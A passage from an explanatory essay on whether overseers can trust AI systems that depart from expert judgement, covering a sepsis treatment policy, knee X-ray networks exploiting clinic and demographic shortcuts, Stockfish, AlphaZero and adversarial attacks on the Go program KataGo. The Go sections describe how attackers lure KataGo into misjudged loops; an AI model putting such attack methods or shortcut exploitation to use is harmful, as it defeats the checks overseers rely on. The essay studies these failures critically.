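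Two other pieces of evidence for the policy are weaker than they look. The team's simulation predicted that 22.47% of patients would die under the doctors' treatment, almost exactly the actual 22.5%, but this doesn't show that the simulation could predict what would happen under different treatment. The original paper also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones died least often. Jeter and colleagues objected that patients who got extra fluid may have been sicker to begin with. The team acknowledged another flaw in its reply: the graph averaged each patient's doses, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

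Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for use on patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as doctors treat them.

### What trials have tested since

Randomised trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. The reply cited a trial in which giving vasopressors earlier improved control of shock, and CLASSIC, a small trial whose results seemed to favour less fluid. Larger trials gave the advice less support. The CLASSIC group repeated its comparison in a full trial in 2022, and 42.3% of patients given less fluid died within 90 days, against 42.1% of those given the usual amount. In CLOVERS, an American trial published in 2023, 14.0% of patients given less fluid and earlier vasopressors died, against 14.9% of those given more fluid, a difference that chance could easily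 explain.

These trials applied the same broad strategy to everyone in a group, whereas the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient's state. Its policy could therefore still be better than either strategy. But the trials make it harder to believe that a general shift from fluids to vasopressors would halve deaths.

Research on newer policies has often continued to rely on old records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) used the same Boston database because the researchers did not test on live patients. It measured, among other things, how often the policy agreed with doctors. This measure can reveal strange advice but cannot show that the policy would do better than the doctors.

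Other studies have examined how doctors use the advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based its work with clinicians on the AI Clinician. It noted that earlier AI systems for sepsis, most of which did not recommend treatments, had tended not to change treatment or outcomes once hospitals introduced them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared the plans of clinicians who did and did not see AI advice, and checked whether the advice moved their plans towards the doses it mentioned or nearby ones. Such a comparison can show that advice changes decisions, but not whether those changes save lives.

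### What randomisation can settle

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start, including unrecorded ones, should be due to luck. In the invented asthma example, if 500 asthma patients were assigned to each kind of care, about 30 would die in intensive care and 100 in ordinary care. Scrambling or removing inputs could not reveal that difference, because those tests measure what a policy relies on or how well it predicts outcomes under the old treatment.

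Doctors would rightly refuse to run that trial. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to randomly assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital, and suggested giving a random selection of doctors access to the model's predictions instead. If those doctors treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well as other doctors' patients, that would support using the model. Researchers would also have to report results separately for groups such as patients with asthma, because a small group could suffer badly without much change in the overall death rate.

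A sepsis trial is easier to justify where doctors are unsure which doses are best. If the AI Clinician cut deaths from 16% to 8%, a trial with about 260 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut deaths only to 14%, which would still save many lives, the trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group for the same chance.

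## Knee X-rays: a better account of pain and a false test for beer drinking

The Osteoarthritis Initiative is an American study that began examining people in 2004. It followed 4,796 men and women aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Clinics X-rayed their knees at repeated visits and asked about their pain, health and habits.

Two teams later trained networks on these X-rays, both using ResNet-18, a standard design for image recognition. In 2021, a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson published a network that predicted how much pain people reported. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire published networks that predicted who avoided beer and who avoided refried beans. The pain result deserves more belief than the beer result, but not because of the data or the design, which were very similar.

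### What the standard grade misses

Radiologists usually rate knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, from 0 to 4. They look for a narrowed space between the bones, bony spurs, and hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage. The rating is partly subjective. *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* cites a study in which the reliability of repeat gradings by the same person was only 0.67 to 0.73.

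The grade is also a poor guide to pain. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, found that some people with grade 0 knees reported severe pain and some with grade 4 knees reported none.

Pierson's team asked whether this weakness helped explain a racial gap in pain. On a questionnaire that runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain), Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. Earlier researchers had taken results like this to mean that most of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the grade was developed in the 1950s in white British populations, so it might not capture damage that matters in other people. The source of the pain affects treatment, because surgery can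 help only with causes inside the knee.

### Training on what patients reported

The network received an X-ray of both knees and predicted the pain score for one of them. In training, it minimised

$$(Y - \hat Y)^2 + \lambda \sum_j (C_j - \hat C_j)^2$$

where $Y$ is the reported pain score, each $C_j$ is one of 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the radiologists' features count. Pierson's team added them to steer the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image. So the network did learn from experts, but it never received the grade as an input, and its pain score was free to depart from the grade.

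The team trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Both figures are low. To see how much of the racial gap each measure explained, the team fitted

$$\text{pain} = a + b \cdot \text{group} + c \cdot \text{severity}$$

Here $b$ is the gap that remains between patients with the same severity. It fell from 10.6 points to 9.7 when the grade measured severity, and to 6.1 when the network did. The team repeated this analysis for income and education. It also retrained the network five times, each time holding out one of the study's five clinics for testing.

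| Gap in reported pain | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network | Network's share at clinics left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% | 31% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 16% | 32% | 27% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% | 20% |

The network performed somewhat worse at unfamiliar clinics but still explained more than the grade did there (7%, 13% and 3%). *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in its headline that the approach "could eliminate racial bias" in diagnosing pain, but more than half of the racial gap remained.

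### Whether the network recognised damage or race

A measure can "explain" a racial gap in this sense without detecting any damage. If the network had identified only each patient's race, it would have explained the whole gap. This is a realistic worry because *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that networks can identify race from chest X-rays and several other kinds of scan.

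The network still predicted pain after Pierson's team adjusted for race, income and education. A one-point difference in the predicted score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain before the adjustment and a 0.83-point difference after it. The network also did better than the grade within each group. These results show that it had learned more than race, but race could still account for part of the 43%. Suppose a network measures damage that is equally common in both groups, then lowers its predicted score by five points whenever an X-ray looks like a Black patient's. It would still predict pain well within each group and would seem to explain nearly half of the 10.6-point gap.

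In a more helpful experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the racial gap by roughly a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The team takes this to mean that diverse data helped the networks find damage that matters in underserved patients. But a network that had learned to recognise race would show the same improvement. The reduction of a fifth is therefore better supported than the further reduction from diverse data, though even that fifth could partly reflect something like body weight, if it differs between the groups.

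*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a more direct test for such reliance, based on training a network on more than one task at once. It notes that this reliance is hard to diagnose because a characteristic such as race may also be causally linked with disease.

### What the network saw in the knee

Pierson's team could not determine which features of the knee the network used. Heat maps highlighted the joint, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the refried-bean network also had saliency maps, which were spurious.

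The team had some evidence that the network had found something radiologists do not record. The 19 scored features explained 73% of the variation in its predictions, and adjusting for them did not weaken the link between its predictions and pain. However, radiologists had scored most of these features only in people who developed at least grade 2 osteoarthritis in one knee, and the team entered zeros for everyone else. A small bony spur in a mildly affected knee would therefore count as absent, so some of the apparently new signal may be familiar damage that nobody recorded.

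Amanda Nelson, an arthritis researcher quoted in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, suspects that the network can detect places where bone is beginning to harden just below the cartilage. The standard grade already includes hardened bone, so if she is right, the network is detecting an earlier or fainter form of it.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson's team attributes the gap to causes inside the knee without offering a causal explanation. The objection is fair, since an X-ray can contain information about pain without showing its cause. For instance, people with sore knees may stand differently during the X-ray, and a network could learn to recognise the stance. The follow-up data make it a little less likely that the network relied only on cues like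 this. Among people who reported the same pain at the start, those with worse predicted scores were more likely to be in severe pain later, and their Kellgren-Lawrence grades also worsened slightly more.

It would be a discovery about knees if someone identified the feature, found it in patients outside this study, and showed that it contributes to pain. Later work hasn't done this. Hill and colleagues also predicted pain from these X-rays and accounted for 14% of the variation, but they used the same patients, so their result confirms the calculation more than the discovery. Their typical error was 15.7 points, compared with about 16.9 for predicting the average score for everyone. They still argued that a network's success sets a minimum for how much of people's pain comes from the knee's structure. That follows only if the network's predictions are based on the knee's structure, and two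 of the same researchers soon gave reasons to doubt that they are.

### Predicting beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling chose to predict two things that a knee X-ray should not reveal, whether a patient avoids beer and whether they avoid refried beans. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays from 4,789 patients, along with what those patients had said about both when they joined the study. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* confirms that the images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The neural networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for avoiding beer and 0.63 for avoiding beans, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

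These scores are not much worse than those for pain. Hill and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.78 for extreme pain. *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* (Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.72 for pain, using the more detailed MRI scans from the same study. An overseer with only the scores could not have told which of these networks had learned something about knees.

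The beer network probably succeeded partly by identifying the clinic where each X-ray was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify the clinic from an X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed between clinics, so a network can identify the clinic and predict whatever is typical of its patients. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* lists race, gender and the model of the X-ray machine among the other cues.

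A single cue of this kind can be enough to predict beer drinking better than chance. In an invented example where 60% of women and 30% of men avoided beer, and the study had equal numbers of each, a network that recognised only a patient's sex would reach an AUC of 0.65. Its success would come from a real correlation between sex and beer drinking, and would not show that beer leaves a mark on the knee.

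### What happened when the team blocked a cue

The team tried to remove the cues they knew about, such as the machine's manufacturer and differences between clinics. Dartmouth Health describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the networks learned other patterns instead, which Hill called "pernicious".

This happens because training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error. While the clinic is easy to recognise, also learning the patient's sex or the machine's settings lowers the error little further. Once someone hides the clinic, those weaker cues become more useful, and some of them help the network identify the clinic again. The COVID-19 classifiers behaved similarly when researchers cropped the edges of the X-rays. Hill and colleagues had also cropped their images to keep their pain network from learning marks left by particular clinics, but the beer study makes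 it doubtful that cropping was enough.

The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken, but this probably contributed little to the beer result, since the patients answered the diet questions only when they joined the study. The researchers, quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, caution that the ability to learn such a cue "merely establishes potential", but Ocean State Media reports that the networks did use race, gender and location.

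Using the prediction of beer drinking as a baseline may be more useful than looking for every cue. A team that believes it has found a new sign of disease could train the same network, on the same images, to predict something the images should not reveal. If the network does about as well on that task, its original score is poor evidence of a discovery.

### Why the pain result is still more credible

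The pain result has a plausible mechanism, since X-rays show joint damage and damaged joints hurt. *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis*, a review, describes a network by Chang and colleagues that distinguished painful knees on MRI scans with an AUC of 0.808. Most of the regions it highlighted contained excess fluid and inflamed joint lining. This is limited evidence for how a network could detect pain from X-rays, because X-rays show soft tissue poorly and the highlighting comes from a saliency map, which may not show what the network relied on.

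Plausible explanations are also easy to invent. Beer can add weight, extra weight strains the knee, and a network can probably detect body weight from an X-ray, so an author could have explained the beer result plausibly. And an overseer who accepted only plausible results would reject any discovery that experts found surprising. A known mechanism makes a result more likely to be true, but the result still needs to be tested.

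The tests that Pierson's team ran are stronger evidence. The team adjusted for clinic, visit, age, sex, body weight, past injuries, smoking, drinking and other factors, which together accounted for 32% of the variation in the network's predictions. After the adjustment, a one-point difference in the predicted score still went with a 0.77-point difference in reported pain, down from 0.94. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did at every clinic left out of its training.

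But the beer networks also kept working after their makers removed some known cues, so passing such a test is not enough to establish a discovery. The case for the pain network is stronger because the team adjusted for many cues at once and the network did better than an established measure of joint damage throughout. A cue the team did not adjust for could still account for part of its success. All five clinics also belonged to one study, so leaving one out is a milder test than using X-rays from an unrelated hospital. Pierson's team acknowledges that the result needs checking in independent populations.

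### Patients' reports or experts' labels

Both studies used self-reports, so self-reporting can't make one more credible than the other. Kelli Allen, a rheumatology researcher quoted by The Science Writer, says that self-reports will always be the best way to measure pain, but people also know whether they drink beer.

The choice of target also matters because it limits what a network can learn beyond the radiologists' grade. As a check, Pierson's team trained the same kind of network to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. It accounted for 87% of the variation in the grade, far more than any network managed for pain, which made it the better model by the usual standards. But a network trained only to reproduce the grade learns to ignore whatever radiologists overlook, and a perfect score would mean that it had copied their omissions too. Training on pain let the network make correct predictions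 that differed from the grade.

Patients' reports have drawbacks too. They are noisy. Hill and colleagues note that a change of less than about 20 points in one person's score may be measurement error, and 20 points is nearly twice the average racial gap. Averages over many patients are much steadier. Reports also reflect everything that affects how people experience pain, including stress and poverty. If an X-ray contains clues to a patient's circumstances, a network trained on pain can improve its predictions by learning them, while one trained on the grade would gain much less.

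A surgeon needs to know whether an operation would relieve the pain, which is not quite what either target measures. Pierson's team calculated that if doctors used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would double, from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative and had no data on how the newly eligible patients would fare. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning surgery to some people with severe pain, a low grade and a bad score from the network.

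## Chess and Go programs that set aside human principles

Anyone who doubts a chess or Go program's policy can test it in an afternoon by playing it against another program, whereas doctors would need a trial lasting years to learn whether surgery based on the knee network's predictions relieves pain. Both players also see the whole board, so the program has the same information about the position as an expert. But it can set aside a principle, such as keeping the king safe or not giving up a queen for lesser pieces. The essential input in these games is therefore a judgement that experts derive from the board. A program that breaks the principle may never have learned to make that judgement, or it may make it but give it less weight than experts do.

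### The formula that Stockfish's developers deleted

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. It chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies and scoring the positions they lead to. For years, it calculated the score with a formula written by experts, which added up terms for material (the total value of a side's pieces), king safety, pawn structure, mobility and other things that chess books teach. Since version 12, Stockfish has also had a neural network, which takes in little more than the locations of the pieces and has learned from data how to score a position.

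In the summer of 2023, Stockfish's developers deleted its classical evaluation formula, which made up about a quarter of the code. In the note accompanying the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, they describe the formula as probably the best of its class but no longer important to the program's strength. They had kept it for five releases, hoping to find ideas in it for new network inputs or search improvements, but they never did.

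To measure the loss, they played the program without the formula against the program with it 100,000 times. The version without it won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew 49,492. With half a point for each draw, it scored 49.66%. Chess players convert such scores into differences in Elo rating. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent should have an average score of

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

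Equal players each score 0.5, and a player who is 100 Elo points stronger scores about 0.64. The score of 0.4966 corresponds to −2.35 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.1. Two further tests of 100,000 games gave −1.74 and −1.70. So the formula was still helping, but so little that it takes tens of thousands of games to detect.

The difference of about two Elo points measures how much Stockfish's network still gained from the experts' formula in lopsided games, not the value of centuries of chess knowledge. By 2023, Stockfish used the formula only in nearly decided positions, where one side was far ahead in material and the formula's speed mattered more than its inaccuracies. The network evaluated all other positions in both versions. When Stockfish used the formula alone, it was about 250 Elo weaker than with the network, so it would score about 19% against the newer version.

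Neither figure measures the value of king safety. The network receives the position of every piece, so it can compute how exposed a king is. The ablation test deleted a formula that already contributed almost nothing, and the network may contain the same knowledge in another form.

The developers suggested in their note that deleting the formula might lead to a faster, less accurate network for some positions. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, included a second network for quickly scoring easily decided positions. It was up to 27 Elo stronger than the previous release, though other changes contributed to that gain.

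### Whether the experts' knowledge survived in the network

Stockfish's network learned from millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth. Before the network existed, Stockfish's searches relied on the experts' formula. If the first networks learned from those searches, they learned partly from the experts, and later networks may have inherited some of that knowledge from earlier networks' scores.

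Unlike training a knee X-ray network on radiologists' grades, this would not have limited the chess network to the experts' level, because a search corrects the formula it uses. The formula may rate a king as safe, but if the search finds a forced checkmate four moves later, the position gets a losing score. A network trained on such scores can learn to recognise dangers that the formula misses.

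Stockfish is poor evidence that a program can play well without human principles, because those principles may have shaped its training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero is better evidence because it started with the rules of chess and no human games, and learned by playing against itself.

### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the game's result. A tree search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations and choose a move. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final results more accurately.

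In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether this process had produced anything resembling human chess concepts. They ran positions from human games through the network and trained linear probes to read concepts from its internal activity. The concepts included the terms of an older Stockfish formula and 116 that the team programmed, such as whether a side has both its bishops. Probes on the raw board or an untrained network did poorly for many concepts. After about 32,000 of the million training steps, probes on the network became much more accurate.

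A probe can succeed even if the network makes no use of the concept, so the team also tested how well human concepts could reproduce AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position. They fitted

$$\hat v = \tanh\Big(b + \sum_i w_i c_i\Big)$$

where $\hat v$ approximates the result that the network predicts, each $c_i$ is the score of one concept, $w_i$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the only concepts were the differences in the number of each piece, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. When the concepts were six broad terms from Stockfish's formula, material gained weight first. King safety, threats and mobility became substantially more important only after about 32,000 steps. The weight for one term, "imbalance", returned to almost zero. Probes could read it from the network's early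 layers but not from the end of its main body, which suggests that the network computed something like it and then made little direct use of it.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version at 64,000 steps differed from the one at 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety, and that the version at 128,000 steps was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. His assessment agrees well with the weights.

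McGrath and colleagues caution that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation. A position with a safe king may also be good for other reasons, and the network could be responding to those. Still, the results make it unlikely that AlphaZero exposes its king because it cannot represent the danger. It more likely gives something else greater weight.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at the level of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. The deeper layers may combine the concepts into something that has no human name, or they may keep them in a form the tests could not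 read, so the fall does not prove that the network discards them.

### How to search for concepts that people lack

If AlphaZero contains human concepts, it may also contain non-human ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some and teach them to people. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo apart, which means the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. The ideas that decide such positions probably emerged late in training, so they are less likely to be elementary.

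In each position, AlphaZero's search considers many continuations and prefers one of them. The team compared the network's activity along the preferred continuation with its activity along a worse one, and looked for a direction that separated the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is a list of numbers describing the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, $z_t^{-}$ is the same for the worse one, and $T$ is the number of moves compared. The vector $v$ represents the concept. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of its entries, leaves most of the entries at zero. If the preferred continuation works by keeping something low, such as the danger of losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality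 as written, so a practical version needs some margin between the two sides.)

A vector may pass this test by chance. One of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers, which makes it easy to find a combination that separates a few sequences of moves. The team therefore added two filters.

The first test was teachability. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which also showed strong play but did not share the concept. The student learned much more from the concept positions. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it reached a level that had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This test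 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. The team recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and, separately, on positions from grandmasters' games. From each set they derived a list of basic patterns, $u_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero and $u_i^{h}$ for humans, and measured how well the first $k$ patterns in each list could rebuild the concept:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

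The multipliers $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the values that give the best fit. A positive result means the human patterns leave a larger error, and the team kept a concept only if the result was positive for every $k$ they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

The novelty filter could let through an idea that people already know, because it compares their games with AlphaZero's, as AlphaZero's network represents them, rather than comparing their knowledge directly. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies, perhaps because their opponents avoid those positions.

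### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

One of the resulting puzzles shows how AlphaZero can break a principle for a good reason. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster given the puzzle moved a bishop to e3, a natural choice that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the grandmaster's square. White's only apparent gain is that Black's pawn now stands on h6.

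In the main continuation, Black castles and the two sides exchange pieces on d4, leaving White's queen there. Black then moves a knight to g4, opening a line for a bishop to attack the queen. Most players would save the queen. AlphaZero, playing White, captures the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and then captures the bishop. By the usual count, it has given up nine points for six. It wins nothing back immediately and continues developing its pieces.

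According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position but would be losing if Black's pawn were not on h6. This counterfactual shows that White's advantage depends on the pawn, whose advance has weakened the shelter of Black's king. So when AlphaZero gives up material, it relies on king safety, another principle that every strong player knows. Its play is novel in spending two moves to create a small weakness and then valuing it so highly.

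In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero, playing White, neglects the safety of its own king. The king stands on b1, sheltered partly by the pawn in front of it. After several preparatory moves, AlphaZero advances this pawn to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check. The king moves into the corner. White then brings its queen to b2, sacrifices a knight in the centre, moves a rook to a3, and captures a pawn on a6 with a bishop. The pawn advance has opened lines on that side of the board, and White uses them to attack. The grandmaster missed the ideas in both positions and described the pawn advance as "not natural".

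These moves are easier to trust than the pain network's predictions because people can examine them without relying on the system that produced them, as they can with a mathematical proof. A sceptic can set up the position, try other replies for Black and analyse it with a different program. It is harder to check that the two puzzles illustrate a single concept. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles have in common for AlphaZero.

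### What four grandmasters learned

The team then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a total that apparently counts the first batch twice.

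| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

Schut and colleagues report the last two individual gains as 16 and 6 points. The 16 is due to rounding, and the 6 would be correct if the fourth grandmaster had solved 7 of 16.

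All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Across the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but their breakdown of better, equal and worse results implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still more than chance would usually produce. The grandmaster with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, as one would expect if luck had affected the first round.

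The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned that the answer to these puzzles was usually a strange-looking move, rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. They addressed the same problem with their artificial student by also training it on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied such positions, although very few world champions are available to recruit.

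The team counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and another move might have been just as good. McGrath and colleagues found an example of this in a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, where many experts consider two of Black's third moves equally good. Of four separately trained copies of AlphaZero, two gave one of these moves a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative more than 85%. The same answer could therefore count as right or wrong depending on which copy supplied the solution. When Schut and colleagues extracted their concepts, they set aside continuations that AlphaZero valued about equally, which makes such cases less likely among the puzzles. A fairer score would be how much each of the grandmaster's moves worsened the position, as judged by a different strong program.

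Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The individual moves are good evidence that AlphaZero has found ideas that the world's best players overlook. The evidence that those players learned general concepts from it is much weaker.

### Loops of stones that a superhuman program misjudged

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups can survive.

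KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large loop of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the loop.

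The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which would take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Searching further ahead therefore helped KataGo, but it could not make up for a network that misjudged the positions the search reached.

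Yet the attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this combination of results because they put every player on a single scale, which works well only when a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. Based on their games against each other alone, the attacker would be rated about 620 points above KataGo, a program that beats professionals. KataGo's high rating describes how it does against opponents who try to play good Go, and it had met few others before this attack.

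People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### A rule that works more than 99.9% of the time

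In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested why the network misjudges groups that form a loop. The network may estimate a group's liberties with a simple local rule, in which each part of the board passes a count to its neighbours. This can give about the right total for an ordinary group, but on a loop the count could travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again and judges the group safer than it is. The developer estimated that this kind of rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases. Training would then do little to replace it with a more complicated one. The developer was more than 70% confident that this was broadly what had happened.

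If so, the rule is a shortcut. It depends on large loops being rare, as they are in self-play, but they stop being rare when an opponent builds them on purpose. As with the rare drug allergy in the first section, an average hides the cases that matter. But an opponent, unlike a patient with an allergy, can deliberately make the rare case happen in nearly every game.

AlphaZero and KataGo both learned through self-play, and both depart from human judgement with great confidence. When people examine these departures, they find AlphaZero's queen sacrifice sound and KataGo's confidence in a surrounded loop of stones mistaken. An overseer could not have known which departure to trust from the program's strength or the way it learned.

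### Three attempts to repair the weakness

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions that contained loops, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning against the retrained networks, even when those networks searched very little. An overseer who tested only against that attacker would have concluded that the problem was gone.

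Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against a retrained network, and the attacker began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with later versions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work, adds a figure for the December 2023 network with more search.

| KataGo network | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
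|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining on loops | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Each version of KataGo faced a different attacker, so the rise from 27 to 56% does not mean that KataGo became more vulnerable between December 2023 and May 2024. Each new version played far above human level by ordinary standards but still lost often to an attacker trained against it. The May 2024 network's training included positions from the attack on its predecessor, yet it lost more than half its games to an attacker that formed a larger, oblong loop.

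Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic repair, alternating nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 search steps. The team also trained a separate attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more.

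The attackers mostly varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and the defence about equally easy each time. The network seems to have learned to recognise particular loops without learning what they have in common. Similarly, the medical image model learned to refuse black images but kept answering questions about another patient's X-ray.

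As a third repair, the team replaced the type of network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. This fits the idea of a local counting rule. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a new attacker when it searched 65,536 steps. The original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games when the program searched less. These results count against the part of the developer's explanation that blames convolutional networks. They do not rule out the other part, that training contained too few loops, and Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play.

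Readers of *Beyond the Board* wondered whether some of the later attacks exploited a different flaw. KataGo's developer replied that the attack on the transformer and the one that won 81% of games still relied on loops. Another attack, which did not use loops, induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 steps but worked less well against deeper search. Fixing the problem with loops would therefore not have made KataGo safe from every attack.

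Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

### How strong KataGo looks in ordinary play

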